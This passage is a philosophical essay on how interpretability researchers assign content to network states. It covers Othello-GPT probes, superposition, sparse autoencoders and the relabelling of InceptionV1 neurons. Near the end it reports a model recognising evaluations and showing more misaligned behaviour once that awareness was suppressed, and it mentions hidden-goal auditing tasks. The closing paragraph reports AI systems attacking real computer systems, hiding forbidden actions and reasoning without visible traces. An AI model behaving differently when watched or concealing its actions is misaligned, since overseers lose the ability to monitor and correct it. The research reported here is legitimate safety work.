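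Jerry Fodor's solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) is that mistakes depend on correct uses, but not vice versa. If the direction is about wolves, sledge dogs activate it only because wolves do, and wolves would still activate it if sledge dogs did not. This is hard to test on people, but researchers can edit a network. They could remove the response to wolves and see whether the response to sledge dogs disappears too, then try the reverse. But the test might not settle the matter. If the direction responds to packs, snow and howling in both kinds of text, neither response depends on the other.

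### What training kept

Teleological theories, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander have defended, hold that selection can give a state the function of indicating wolves. The state can then fail to perform its function, as a heart does when it stops. Selection can give the state this function without a designer's intention, which Kripke thought was necessary. In a neural network, training would be the selection process.

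These theories allow for error, but they may leave the function vague. The standard example is a frog that snaps at flies and also at small dark pellets. Its ancestors survived because they ate flies, but almost every small dark moving thing around them was a fly, so it is unclear whether the frog's detector is for flies or for small dark moving things.

A network is easier to test than the frog, because researchers can measure what each response contributes. They could set the wolf direction to zero on texts about sledge dogs and check whether the model's predictions improve. If they do, a teleological theorist has a reason to call those responses mistakes that training failed to remove. If the predictions get worse, the responses were useful, and the direction may have the function of tracking something wider than wolves. Neither result requires anyone to correct the model. But if the predictions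 get worse, researchers would still have several wider labels to choose from, such as "wolf or sledge dog" and "animal that runs in packs over snow".

Another difficulty is that teleological theories make content depend on history. On such a theory, the curve circuit in InceptionV1 got its function from training, while the hand-built copy got its from the people who built it. Two circuits could therefore do the same thing but have different contents, and someone who had only the weights could not tell that the contents differed.

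### What a state does and how states are arranged

According to use theories, a state's content depends on what the state does rather than on what activates it. If turning up a direction makes a system talk about cats or look for them, that is some evidence that the direction is about cats. Chalmers thinks use theories handle abstract concepts such as addition and democracy better than informational theories do, but often leave content indeterminate. He notes that philosophers increasingly combine the two approaches.

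Some theories that explain content by use still depend on a shared practice. Robert Brandom explains content by the inferences people draw, and argues that inferences are correct or incorrect because people hold one another to account for them. A theory that counts only the inferences a network actually makes doesn't need a shared practice, but it has to explain how any of those inferences could be wrong.

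Williams and colleagues mention another family of theories, based on a match between the arrangement of internal states and the arrangement of things outside, like that between a map and a city. These theories face a difficulty because one structure can match many things. For example, the circles in the modular addition network match addition modulo 113, but they match multiplication just as well once someone renames the tokens.

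### Harding's three criteria

Ayonrinde and Jaburi took three conditions from Jacqueline Harding that make several of these ideas testable: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation.

Researchers usually test whether a network's activations contain information about a property by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict the property from them. They test whether the network uses that information by changing the activations and observing what the network does. But according to Williams and colleagues, Harding argues that one common way of deleting a property from activations cannot distinguish it from other properties that occur with it. Deleting "wolf" this way might also delete "snow".

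The third criterion, that a representation can misrepresent, is controversial. Harding includes it because representation should explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything alone, and leaves misrepresentation out of its own list. Chalmers holds that a good theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, but that this possibility does not help determine the content. This criterion matters most for Premise 3, because a state that can misrepresent already has a standard of correctness.

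### Interpreting Karl

In 1973 Donald Davidson described an interpreter who has to work out from behaviour alone what a speaker means and believes. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts and when. But she needs to know what he believes to work out what his sentences mean, and she needs to know what his sentences mean to work out what he believes. Davidson proposed that she assume most of his beliefs are true. If he accepts a sentence whenever it rains and rejects it whenever it is dry, she should translate it as "It is raining". Translating it as "It is dry" would make him wrong every time he accepted or rejected it.

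David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version in which the interpreter starts from all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including those about his brain, and has to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words.

Neither interpreter has to share a practice with the person she interprets. Davidson later moved somewhat closer to Premise 3. In "The Second Person" (1992), he argued that a creature's thoughts have definite objects only if it interacts with another creature and both respond to the same things in the world. But he denied that the two must speak the same language or follow the same rules.

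Chalmers uses this debate to set a goal for interpretability, which is to identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals, as well as its active concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether a system believes that banks often deny loans to some group or has this as a goal. His proposed *thought log* would list a system's attitudes from moment to moment. While a model played chess, the log might record the goal of winning and a judgment, with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 would achieve it. To avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds, he allows "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat could have.

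Chalmers finds Lewis's version closer to mechanistic interpretability because it lets the interpreter use internal mechanisms, whereas Davidson's resembles testing a model from the outside. Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task, since nobody has all the facts about his brain. Researchers do have nearly all the computational facts about a network, so Chalmers suggests starting from those and from relevant facts about the environment.

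Someone can have the facts about a model and still be unsure of its attitudes. In one experiment Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not name the Eiffel Tower when completing "Rome has a tower called". A system that believed the tower was in Rome should presumably get both right. The auditor who read "graded exercise" off a model's activations has a similar problem, because the phrase fits both a model that takes the conversation to be a test and one that represents this only as a possibility.

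### Words with a history

All the physical facts about Karl may not be enough to fix content if content depends on his surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the clear liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is a substance other than H₂O. When people there say "water", they mean that substance, even if the same things go on inside them as inside us. Views on which content depends on the environment or on history are called externalist.

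In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply externalism to AI systems. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network. It gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, so her bank turns her down for a mortgage. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's calculations, but they don't explain this. The same program, trained on different data, could have ended up predicting people's favourite films.

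Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in SmartCredit's history. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and adjusted it until its scores came close to the assessors'. Cappelen and Dever model this explanation on Kripke's theory of names, which is separate from his sceptical argument about rules. On that theory, someone today can refer to Aristotle because a chain of speakers leads back to the people who knew him. As usually stated, the theory relies on human psychology, since each speaker intends to use the name as others did. Cappelen and Dever argue that existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings in this way, and that philosophers should abstract from the human details to get versions that fit machines.

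A language model could inherit content in a similar way. Chalmers mentions the view that such models get the meanings of their words from the language they learned. On that view, "wolf" in a model's output means wolf because the people who wrote its training text used the word that way.

This only partly refutes the practice requirement. Credit assessors have a practice, since they learned from other assessors what counts as a high risk, and colleagues could tell them when they got it wrong. If SmartCredit's scores are about risk because the assessors' scores were, then the standard of correctness does come from a practice, as Premise 3 requires. But neither SmartCredit nor Lucie had to take part in it. Premise 4 could therefore be true and Lucie could still find out what her score means. Cappelen and Dever's view is compatible with the weaker claim that somebody must have a practice, but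 it removes the reason for thinking that researchers and models must share one.

Their view is less helpful with internal states. Lucie also asks the meaning of 13,483, the output of a neuron in the middle of the network. The bank replies that no single neuron means anything. Whether or not the bank is right, no assessor ever wrote down a value for that neuron, so it cannot inherit its content as directly as the score does. The same is true of the wolf direction, because people wrote the word "wolf" in the training text but did not supply the activations.

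### A network that learned Othello

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. One player has black discs and the other has white, and they take turns placing one disc. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, such as "E3", with no rules or description of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. It had not simply memorised games, because a second network, trained on games without one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of just 0.02%.

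The researchers then used probes to predict, from the network's activations, whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes they tried first, which can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in an activation, were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but in a form that was "nonlinear in an essential way".

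Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. They kept the linear probe but replaced the categories "black" and "white" with "mine", for discs that belong to the player about to move, and "yours", for the opponent's discs. The table gives the best accuracy they report for each method at any layer.

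| Method | Categories | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the most common state of each square at each move | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little arithmetic shows why the first linear probe failed. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The colour of the disc is then

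*c* = *m* × *t*

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but cannot multiply them, so it cannot recover the colour even if the activations contain both numbers perfectly. This is the XOR function in another form. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises a worry of this kind about the original result, that the probe and not the network may have computed the board.

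The new categories look obvious in hindsight. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. Nanda and colleagues say the original choice of black and white illustrates the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

### The board and Harding's criteria

The network's activations clearly carry information about the board, but a probe's accuracy can exaggerate how much. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a classifier could do without the activations. Its inputs were which player had placed each disc and how long ago, and it did not compute which discs had since changed colour. When squares were labelled in terms of black and white, it still got 80% right, while a linear probe, which used the activations, got only about 75% in Garg's tests.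 For "mine" and "theirs", the classifier got 81% and the linear probe almost 99%.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" into "black" and back without losing information, so these numbers favour one pair of categories less clearly than they seem to. The linear probe shows that the network makes ownership available in a simple form, which later layers can read by taking a weighted sum.

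There is also good evidence that the network uses these representations. Li and colleagues changed the activations so that their nonlinear probe read one disc as the other colour, and checked whether the network's predictions were legal on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72, simply by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

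So the interventions hardly distinguish between the two interpretations either. At any given move, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning one of my discs into one of yours. The interpretations differ only over a whole game, where one direction can mean "mine" at every move, but read as a colour it would have to switch between "black" and "white" each time the turn changed. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network's attention that draw only on the current player's moves or only on the opponent's, as one would expect if the network computed the board in terms of "mine" and "yours".

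Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, studied how later steps use the board and found that short rules could predict the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. For example, a neuron might be active when one square is empty, the next square on the diagonal is the opponent's and the one after that is the current player's, which makes the empty square a legal move. Removing the neurons for such a pattern made the network less likely to predict the moves that depended on it. But Singh and colleagues wrote their rules in terms of "mine" and "yours" from the start, so the rules' success is weaker evidence that these are the right categories than the comparison of probes is.

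Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the full board becomes correct, so it does not always need the full board to find them. Changing the board representation still changed the network's predictions late in the game, so it may use the board together with shortcuts.

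Harding's third criterion is harder to assess. The interventions produce misrepresentation in one sense, since the activations represent a disc as "mine" when it is "yours", and the network predicts moves for the wrong board. Researchers caused those errors, but the network also makes errors of its own. Its representation of the board becomes less accurate near the end of the game, and Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises to about 7% by the 58th move. They also trained probes to distinguish kinds of illegal move, including moves that would have been legal if it had been the opponent's turn. If the network confused "mine" with "yours" just before making such a move, misrepresentation would explain the failure, as Harding wants.

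One reason to call these states errors is that training favoured accurate representations of the board. A network that represents the wrong owner for a disc will tend to predict illegal moves, which never occurred in its training games. This gives a teleological theory a stronger basis for assigning content than it had with the wolf direction, because the rules of Othello allow far fewer rival labels.

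One version of Li and colleagues' network, trained on championship games, shows the risk of relying on probes alone. Nonlinear probes could correctly read over 90% of the board's squares from it. But Cao and colleagues report others' finding that this network may predict a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both openings lead to the same board. If its predictions depended on a representation of the board, they should not depend on how the board was reached.

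### What corrected the researchers

Li and colleagues had used the wrong concepts, or at least awkward ones, which were later corrected. The network could not have corrected them in conversation, because its vocabulary consists only of 60 squares. Playing Othello against it is a shared activity of a sort, but the concepts were not corrected that way, and no game would have shown the researchers that they should be looking for "mine".

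The correction came from experiments and from other researchers, and the network was a source of evidence, much as a metal is when a chemist weighs it. The gap between the linear and nonlinear probes could have meant either that the network used a complicated code or that the researchers had chosen the wrong categories. A second team, which included one of the original researchers, tried other categories on the same network, and a simpler probe did better.

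Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) refined the concept again in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. They replaced the linear probe's 192 separate directions, one for each combination of a square and a state, with a list of numbers for each square, another for each state, and a rule for combining them. This probe was 99% accurate with just over half as many parameters, and the original directions could be calculated from it. The numbers for the squares also formed a curved surface on which the rows and columns of the board were visible, which is the kind of match relevant to structural theories. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they had learned very similar features of the board.

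A defender of the practice requirement can point out that people still decided what counted as a good description. Nanda and colleagues say that what makes a feature natural may be "in the eye of the beholder". They imagine a neuron that tracks the square of the distance between two objects. Its code would be nonlinear to someone thinking about distance, but linear to someone thinking about Newton's law of gravity, which uses the square of the distance. The word "mine" is also the researchers' interpretation. Lee and colleagues call the same discs "current", for the current player, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the network has any concept of itself as a player.

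This reply supports requiring a practice shared among researchers, but not one that includes the network. The researchers shared the rules of Othello with other people, and those rules determined whose disc was on which square. This let them find out that a direction tracked ownership, and that it was sometimes wrong, without the network taking part in the practice.

The researchers who probed the Othello model had two advantages that an auditor of a language model often lacks. First, they could calculate the true board from the moves, so they knew the right answer for every square. Chalmers notes that probing needs this kind of independent knowledge, which is much harder to get outside artificial settings. Second, every Othello player already had the concept "mine", so someone only had to think of probing for it.

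## How researchers found and named features and circuits

The researchers who probed the Othello network could check their labels against the true board. Most networks have no known correct labels to check against, so researchers have had to find the parts and name them at the same time, and they have changed their minds about both since 2017. This history can help us judge whether they discovered concepts in networks or imposed them. One test is to ask whether a method would have given much the same labels whatever the network had learned, since such labels would reflect the method rather than the network.

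### A fixed list and a lucky find

*Network Dissection*, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, took its labels from a list that people had drawn up in advance. The list had 1,197 concepts, including objects, materials, textures and colours, and came with about 63,000 images marked to show where each concept appeared. For each neuron in an image model, the researchers found the areas of the images where it was most active and measured how well they overlapped with each concept:

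overlap = area covered by both ÷ area covered by either

The neuron got the label of the concept with the largest overlap, as long as this was above 4%.

A neuron could only get a label that was on the list. One that tracked whether something was facing the camera might well have been labelled "dog" if most things facing the camera in the images were dogs. But when Bau and colleagues replaced the neurons with random mixtures of them, which together held exactly the same information, far fewer of the mixtures matched any concept on the list. So the individual neurons fitted human categories in a way that the researchers had not built in.

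In the same year, Alec Radford and two colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's 4,096 units to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and noticed that it relied very heavily on one unit. That unit alone classified about 92% of a standard set of film reviews correctly. When the researchers fixed it at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. The website Frontier Voices quotes Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, on this "sentiment neuron": "I don't know what understanding means, but it's semantics for sure."

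People supplied the concept of a favourable review when they labelled the reviews for the classifier. Researchers discovered that a single unit in a network trained only to predict characters tracked whether a review was favourable.

### Cars among the dogs

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues labelled neurons in InceptionV1 without using a list. They looked at the images that made a neuron most active and used feature visualisation, which starts from noise and adjusts an image until the neuron is as active as possible. They based the label on what they saw, then checked it against the weights. For example, one neuron seemed to respond to cars, and the weights showed that it became active when earlier neurons detected windows at the top of an area and wheels at the bottom.

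In the next layer, the car feature seemed to spread over neurons that mainly responded to dogs. Elsewhere in the network, neuron 4e:55 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, define polysemanticity as networks packing "many unrelated concepts into a single neuron".

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks they built. For instance, five features can share two neurons if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. To read off a feature, one multiplies the activation by the feature's direction, as with the bridge direction in Sonnet, subtracts a threshold,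 and replaces any negative result with zero. The readings below use a threshold of 0.31, with the corners named A to E in order.

| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A and C are both present, the network detects B even though it is absent. This does little harm if A and C rarely occur together. A network that is short of neurons can therefore store many features this way if only a few are present at a time.

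Superposition makes neurons hard to label. As Cammarata describes the theory, the network could have combined its concepts in many other ways that worked almost equally well, so the concepts that share a neuron may have nothing in common. Researchers would have to separate them before they could name anything in the network. By 2025 it was a common view that networks use superposition. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, write that recent evidence suggests networks encode features this way.

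A polysemantic neuron is weak evidence for superposition, though. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways that one neuron can respond to several things. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to each other but at an angle to the neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons uses the direction (1, 1) for cats and (1, −1) for cars. The first neuron responds to both, even though the network has enough dimensions to represent the two features without overlap.

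### What a sparse autoencoder takes for granted

In October 2023 Anthropic announced that it had found "better units of analysis than individual neurons" (quoted on Willison's blog, 2023). The units were directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned. The blogger Goedecke describes how researchers train the autoencoder on activations recorded at one layer while a language model processes a lot of text.

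The autoencoder rebuilds each activation *x* as a sum of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, each multiplied by its strength:

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training in the original version makes the following quantity as small as possible:

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term measures the error in the copy. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the total strength and pushes most strengths to zero. So the method assumes, as superposition does, that an activation is a sum of features and that few of them are present at once. An autoencoder would return a list of sparse directions even for a network that worked in some other way, so the list itself is no evidence for superposition. Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when what the observer sees depends on a theory she already holds, and this applies here because the autoencoder is built on the assumptions of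 superposition.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think features are generally unseen entities, not neurons, which researchers "must posit and discover like subatomic particles". They add in a footnote that sparse autoencoders involve a particular idea of features, as things one can read off linearly, and they do not commit themselves to that idea. The comparison is apt because particle detectors also depend on theory. Physicists trust them partly because detectors built on different principles agree.

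*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a more ambitious assumption, that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. It combines a claim about how networks store information with a claim that each stored item has a single meaning. If only the first claim is true, the catalogue might be complete but full of entries that match no human concept.

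There may also be no single catalogue of a network's features. One part of a network could use a direction for wolves, while another part uses directions for fur, size and wildness. The wolf direction could be the sum of the attribute directions typical of a wolf. An autoencoder could represent the activation as "wolf" or as a list of attributes, and either description would make one of the two parts easy for researchers to follow and the other hard.

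In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested how much the catalogue depends on chance. They trained sparse autoencoders on the same network with the same data, changing only the random starting values. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 directions each, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. A newer type of autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the most active directions instead of applying a penalty, gave less consistent results than the original. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of what the model "truly" uses.

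The other 70% can still be accurate, just as two atlases can divide the same coast into different bays and both be accurate. But a researcher who finds a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in one autoencoder cannot assume that the network itself represents the bridge as a unit, because another run might have produced a "San Francisco landmarks" direction instead.

Thomas Heap and colleagues reported a more worrying result, also in 2025. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and an automatic labelling procedure rated the resulting directions about as interpretable as those from trained models. This is probably because text has structure of its own, some of which survives a pass through random weights. A direction in such a network may be reliably active on the word "bridge", so the label is true of the inputs, but the network hasn't learned to use the direction.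 These labels come from the method and the text, since they would have looked much the same whatever the network had learned. The steering experiment on Sonnet is better evidence that a direction reflects something the model learned, because turning up a direction in a random network would not have produced fluent writing about a bridge.

### Letting language models write the labels

Automatic labelling also began in earnest in 2023. Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, then used it to predict how active the neuron would be on other tokens.

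According to the post on superposition and polysemanticity, only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 (1.7%) had an explanation that captured more than half of the variation in their activity. Cammarata gives the same percentage for neurons that were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Anthropic's researchers had similar trouble with a small one-layer language model. On a rubric that went up to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

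A bad score can come from the labeller as well as the neuron, though most people took these numbers to be about neurons. Cammarata gives the example of a *Titanic* neuron that also seemed to have unrelated functions. Often the neuron was predicting that the word "boat" would come next, and the tool missed this because it used only the text before each token.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that is active both on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely as the next word, but an automatic description of when it is active does not mention the shared name. Anyone who labelled the neuron by its inputs would probably have called it polysemantic. Its output has an obvious label that doesn't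 depend on the researcher's taste, because the word appears in the model's predictions.

### The car circuit, read again

In October 2026, Cammarata published an essay arguing that he and the rest of the field had been wrong. He had helped find the car circuit in 2019, and it was the only such circuit that *Zoom In* showed and the only one he ever saw. He and Olah had thought that the network was storing the car among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that "nothing reads that combination" of neurons. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of that shape.

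The Chinese journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata's team reinterpreted neurons they had thought detected dogs. By tracing how signals moved through the circuit and switching parts of it off, they found that these neurons respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Feature visualisation had misled them because it tended to drift towards dogs, which appear in far more of the training pictures than cars do. The neurons add the information that a car is facing forward to the car signal, which then goes on to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

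The team also relabelled neuron 4e:55. They kept feature visualisation closer to the way real images activate the network, and looked for what made the neuron least active. They concluded that it responds to V shapes, which appear in both cat faces and the fronts of some cars.

According to 高, foxes' faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water also activate the neuron, and round things suppress it. The label "cat face or car front" would not have led anyone to expect a response to a jet of water, which is a good reason to prefer "V shape". A record of correct predictions about images that the team had not looked at when they chose the label would be a stronger reason, because any two things have something in common, and a researcher determined to find a single label for cats and cars will find one.

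Cammarata also tried to cause superposition. His team cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks combine unrelated features when they have too few neurons, each of the ten should have responded to several unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader categories, and one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten curve detectors for different angles. In another test, Cammarata updated InceptionV1's design without changing its size or training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons to the old design and weak tools.

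### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends to related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the network had combined "iy" and "do it yourself" at random.

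Cammarata's team examined the *poles* of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron's poles are its positive and negative activations, taken separately. The team estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. They do not yet understand the other 2–4%. These estimates used different measures from the 2023 figures, which they appear to reverse completely.

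| Model | Year of study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-layer model | 2023 | Rater's median score for a neuron | 0 out of 14 |
| GPT-2 | 2023 | Neurons that met a generous standard for automatic explanations | about 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Poles with one main job | about 90% |

Cammarata calls the audit of Qwen preliminary and says he gave a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one. The share depends on the layer, on how far into the weak activations one looks, and on what counts as "one thing", such as whether related idioms in two languages count as one or two. In small samples of strong activations that he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

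He thinks the exact count matters little, and that why things share a neuron matters more. This is sensible, but the reason they share a neuron may not tell us what the neuron is about. English speakers call a machine for lifting heavy loads a crane because it looks like the long-necked bird. The word has two meanings even though we can trace how it passed from the bird to the machine, and people who use it for the machine aren't making a mistake about birds. Similarly, the history of the "iy" neuron shows that its activity on "do it yourself" is no accident, but it doesn't settle whether the neuron has one content or two, or whether its activity on that phrase began as an error.

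### Replies and further tests

The essay drew both praise and scepticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

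Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, just as a person can know the main use of most words in a language and still understand very little of its literature.

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more systematic evidence. The researchers studied another Qwen model, in which most neurons are divided into groups called experts and only some groups are used on each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single computational role or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers grouped a neuron's activity by what the rest of the network did with it, and treated similarity of meaning as a secondary question. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

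They also had AI agents describe neurons in plain English and tested the descriptions. Using these descriptions, a second model distinguished text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because random text contains few near misses. In a test that was harder to pass by luck, a model given only a neuron's description wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that fitted only the examples it came from would be unlikely to produce such text.

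inneratom-ai (2026) soon tested these claims in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measuring how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues' method had left alone the neurons that are always on in the model they used. Counting those neurons raises the share that the method keeps from about 8% to about 18%. An explanation of a single token that mentions 286,000 neurons is too long for anyone to grasp, however clear each label is, though these results don't show that any label is wrong. inneratom-ai has promised a separate study of the 90% figure.

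Shone and Dunlap, working in a programme run by Anthropic, studied what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Changing one fact in a model usually meant changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they chose neurons partly by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

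testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, found the Goodfire work well thought through but pointed out that nobody outside the large companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs. The post also recalls that one of the original aims of mechanistic interpretability was to anticipate problems that arise when models meet new situations. A label that fits the usual run of text may fail in exactly those situations.

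### What made the corrections possible

As with the Othello network, it was researchers who replaced the label "dog". One of them had chosen that label, and other researchers are now checking their work. So this history also supports the idea that a practice among researchers is enough to correct labels.

This episode gives reason to doubt how well the practice works. If Cammarata is right, the misreading lasted about six years, during which much of the field built tools to untangle networks that may not have been tangled. The evidence that first persuaded many people was a single circuit. Agreement among experts was a poor guide to whether the label was correct, and it would have been just as poor if they had followed Wittgenstein's account of rules exactly.

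The old labels were not arbitrary, even though better tools led researchers to replace them. Neuron 4e:55 is active on cat faces and the fronts of cars, and its new label, V shapes, has to account for that. The "dog" neurons are active on dogs. In both cases the old label fitted the examples that researchers had looked at and failed on others, much like the label "lying" for a direction that responds to averted eyes. The next tools may replace "V shapes" too, and someone could argue from this that the labels never had firm support. But later labels cover the earlier cases and more, which would be surprising if researchers were simply projecting their own categories onto the network.

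The most secure correction concerned weights rather than meaning. Researchers can determine from the weights whether any later neuron recovers the car signal from the dog neurons, without deciding what the dog neurons represent. It is harder to settle whether a neuron has "one main job". Tigges and colleagues admit that the answer can depend on what counts as a single concept. Researchers have a convention for this that they can state and apply consistently, but the experiments do not require it.

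### Giving up on a complete account

Meanwhile, two of the field's largest teams had lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

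The team gave several reasons. Progress had been disappointing, and most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered, that of large models that reason at length and use tools. Sparse autoencoders still reproduced activations with significant errors, which showed no sign of going away. Also, when researchers remove one part of a network, other parts take over, which makes it hard to tell what the removed part was doing.

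The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and regretted how it had measured progress. For months it had tried to reduce the copying error without knowing how a given error affected anyone's understanding of the network. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the researchers had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but it mostly did not.

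Their main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. When researchers there tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When they subtracted a direction for "evaluation awareness" from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did no better.

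The DeepMind team wants researchers to judge their work by how well it does on tasks, some of which test understanding fairly directly. In one, a group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden goal, and others who do not know the goal try to find it. Their findings can then be checked against a known answer, which was not possible for most of the work in this history. But *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical post, argues that doing well on tasks and gaining understanding compete in practice, and that work will survive because it beat a simpler method rather than because it produced understanding.

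Anthropic's team announced its own change of priorities on 3 December 2026. Lindsey says that a complete account had proved difficult and safety work had become more urgent. Models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. The team has had more success with tools that translate activations into text, though it does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

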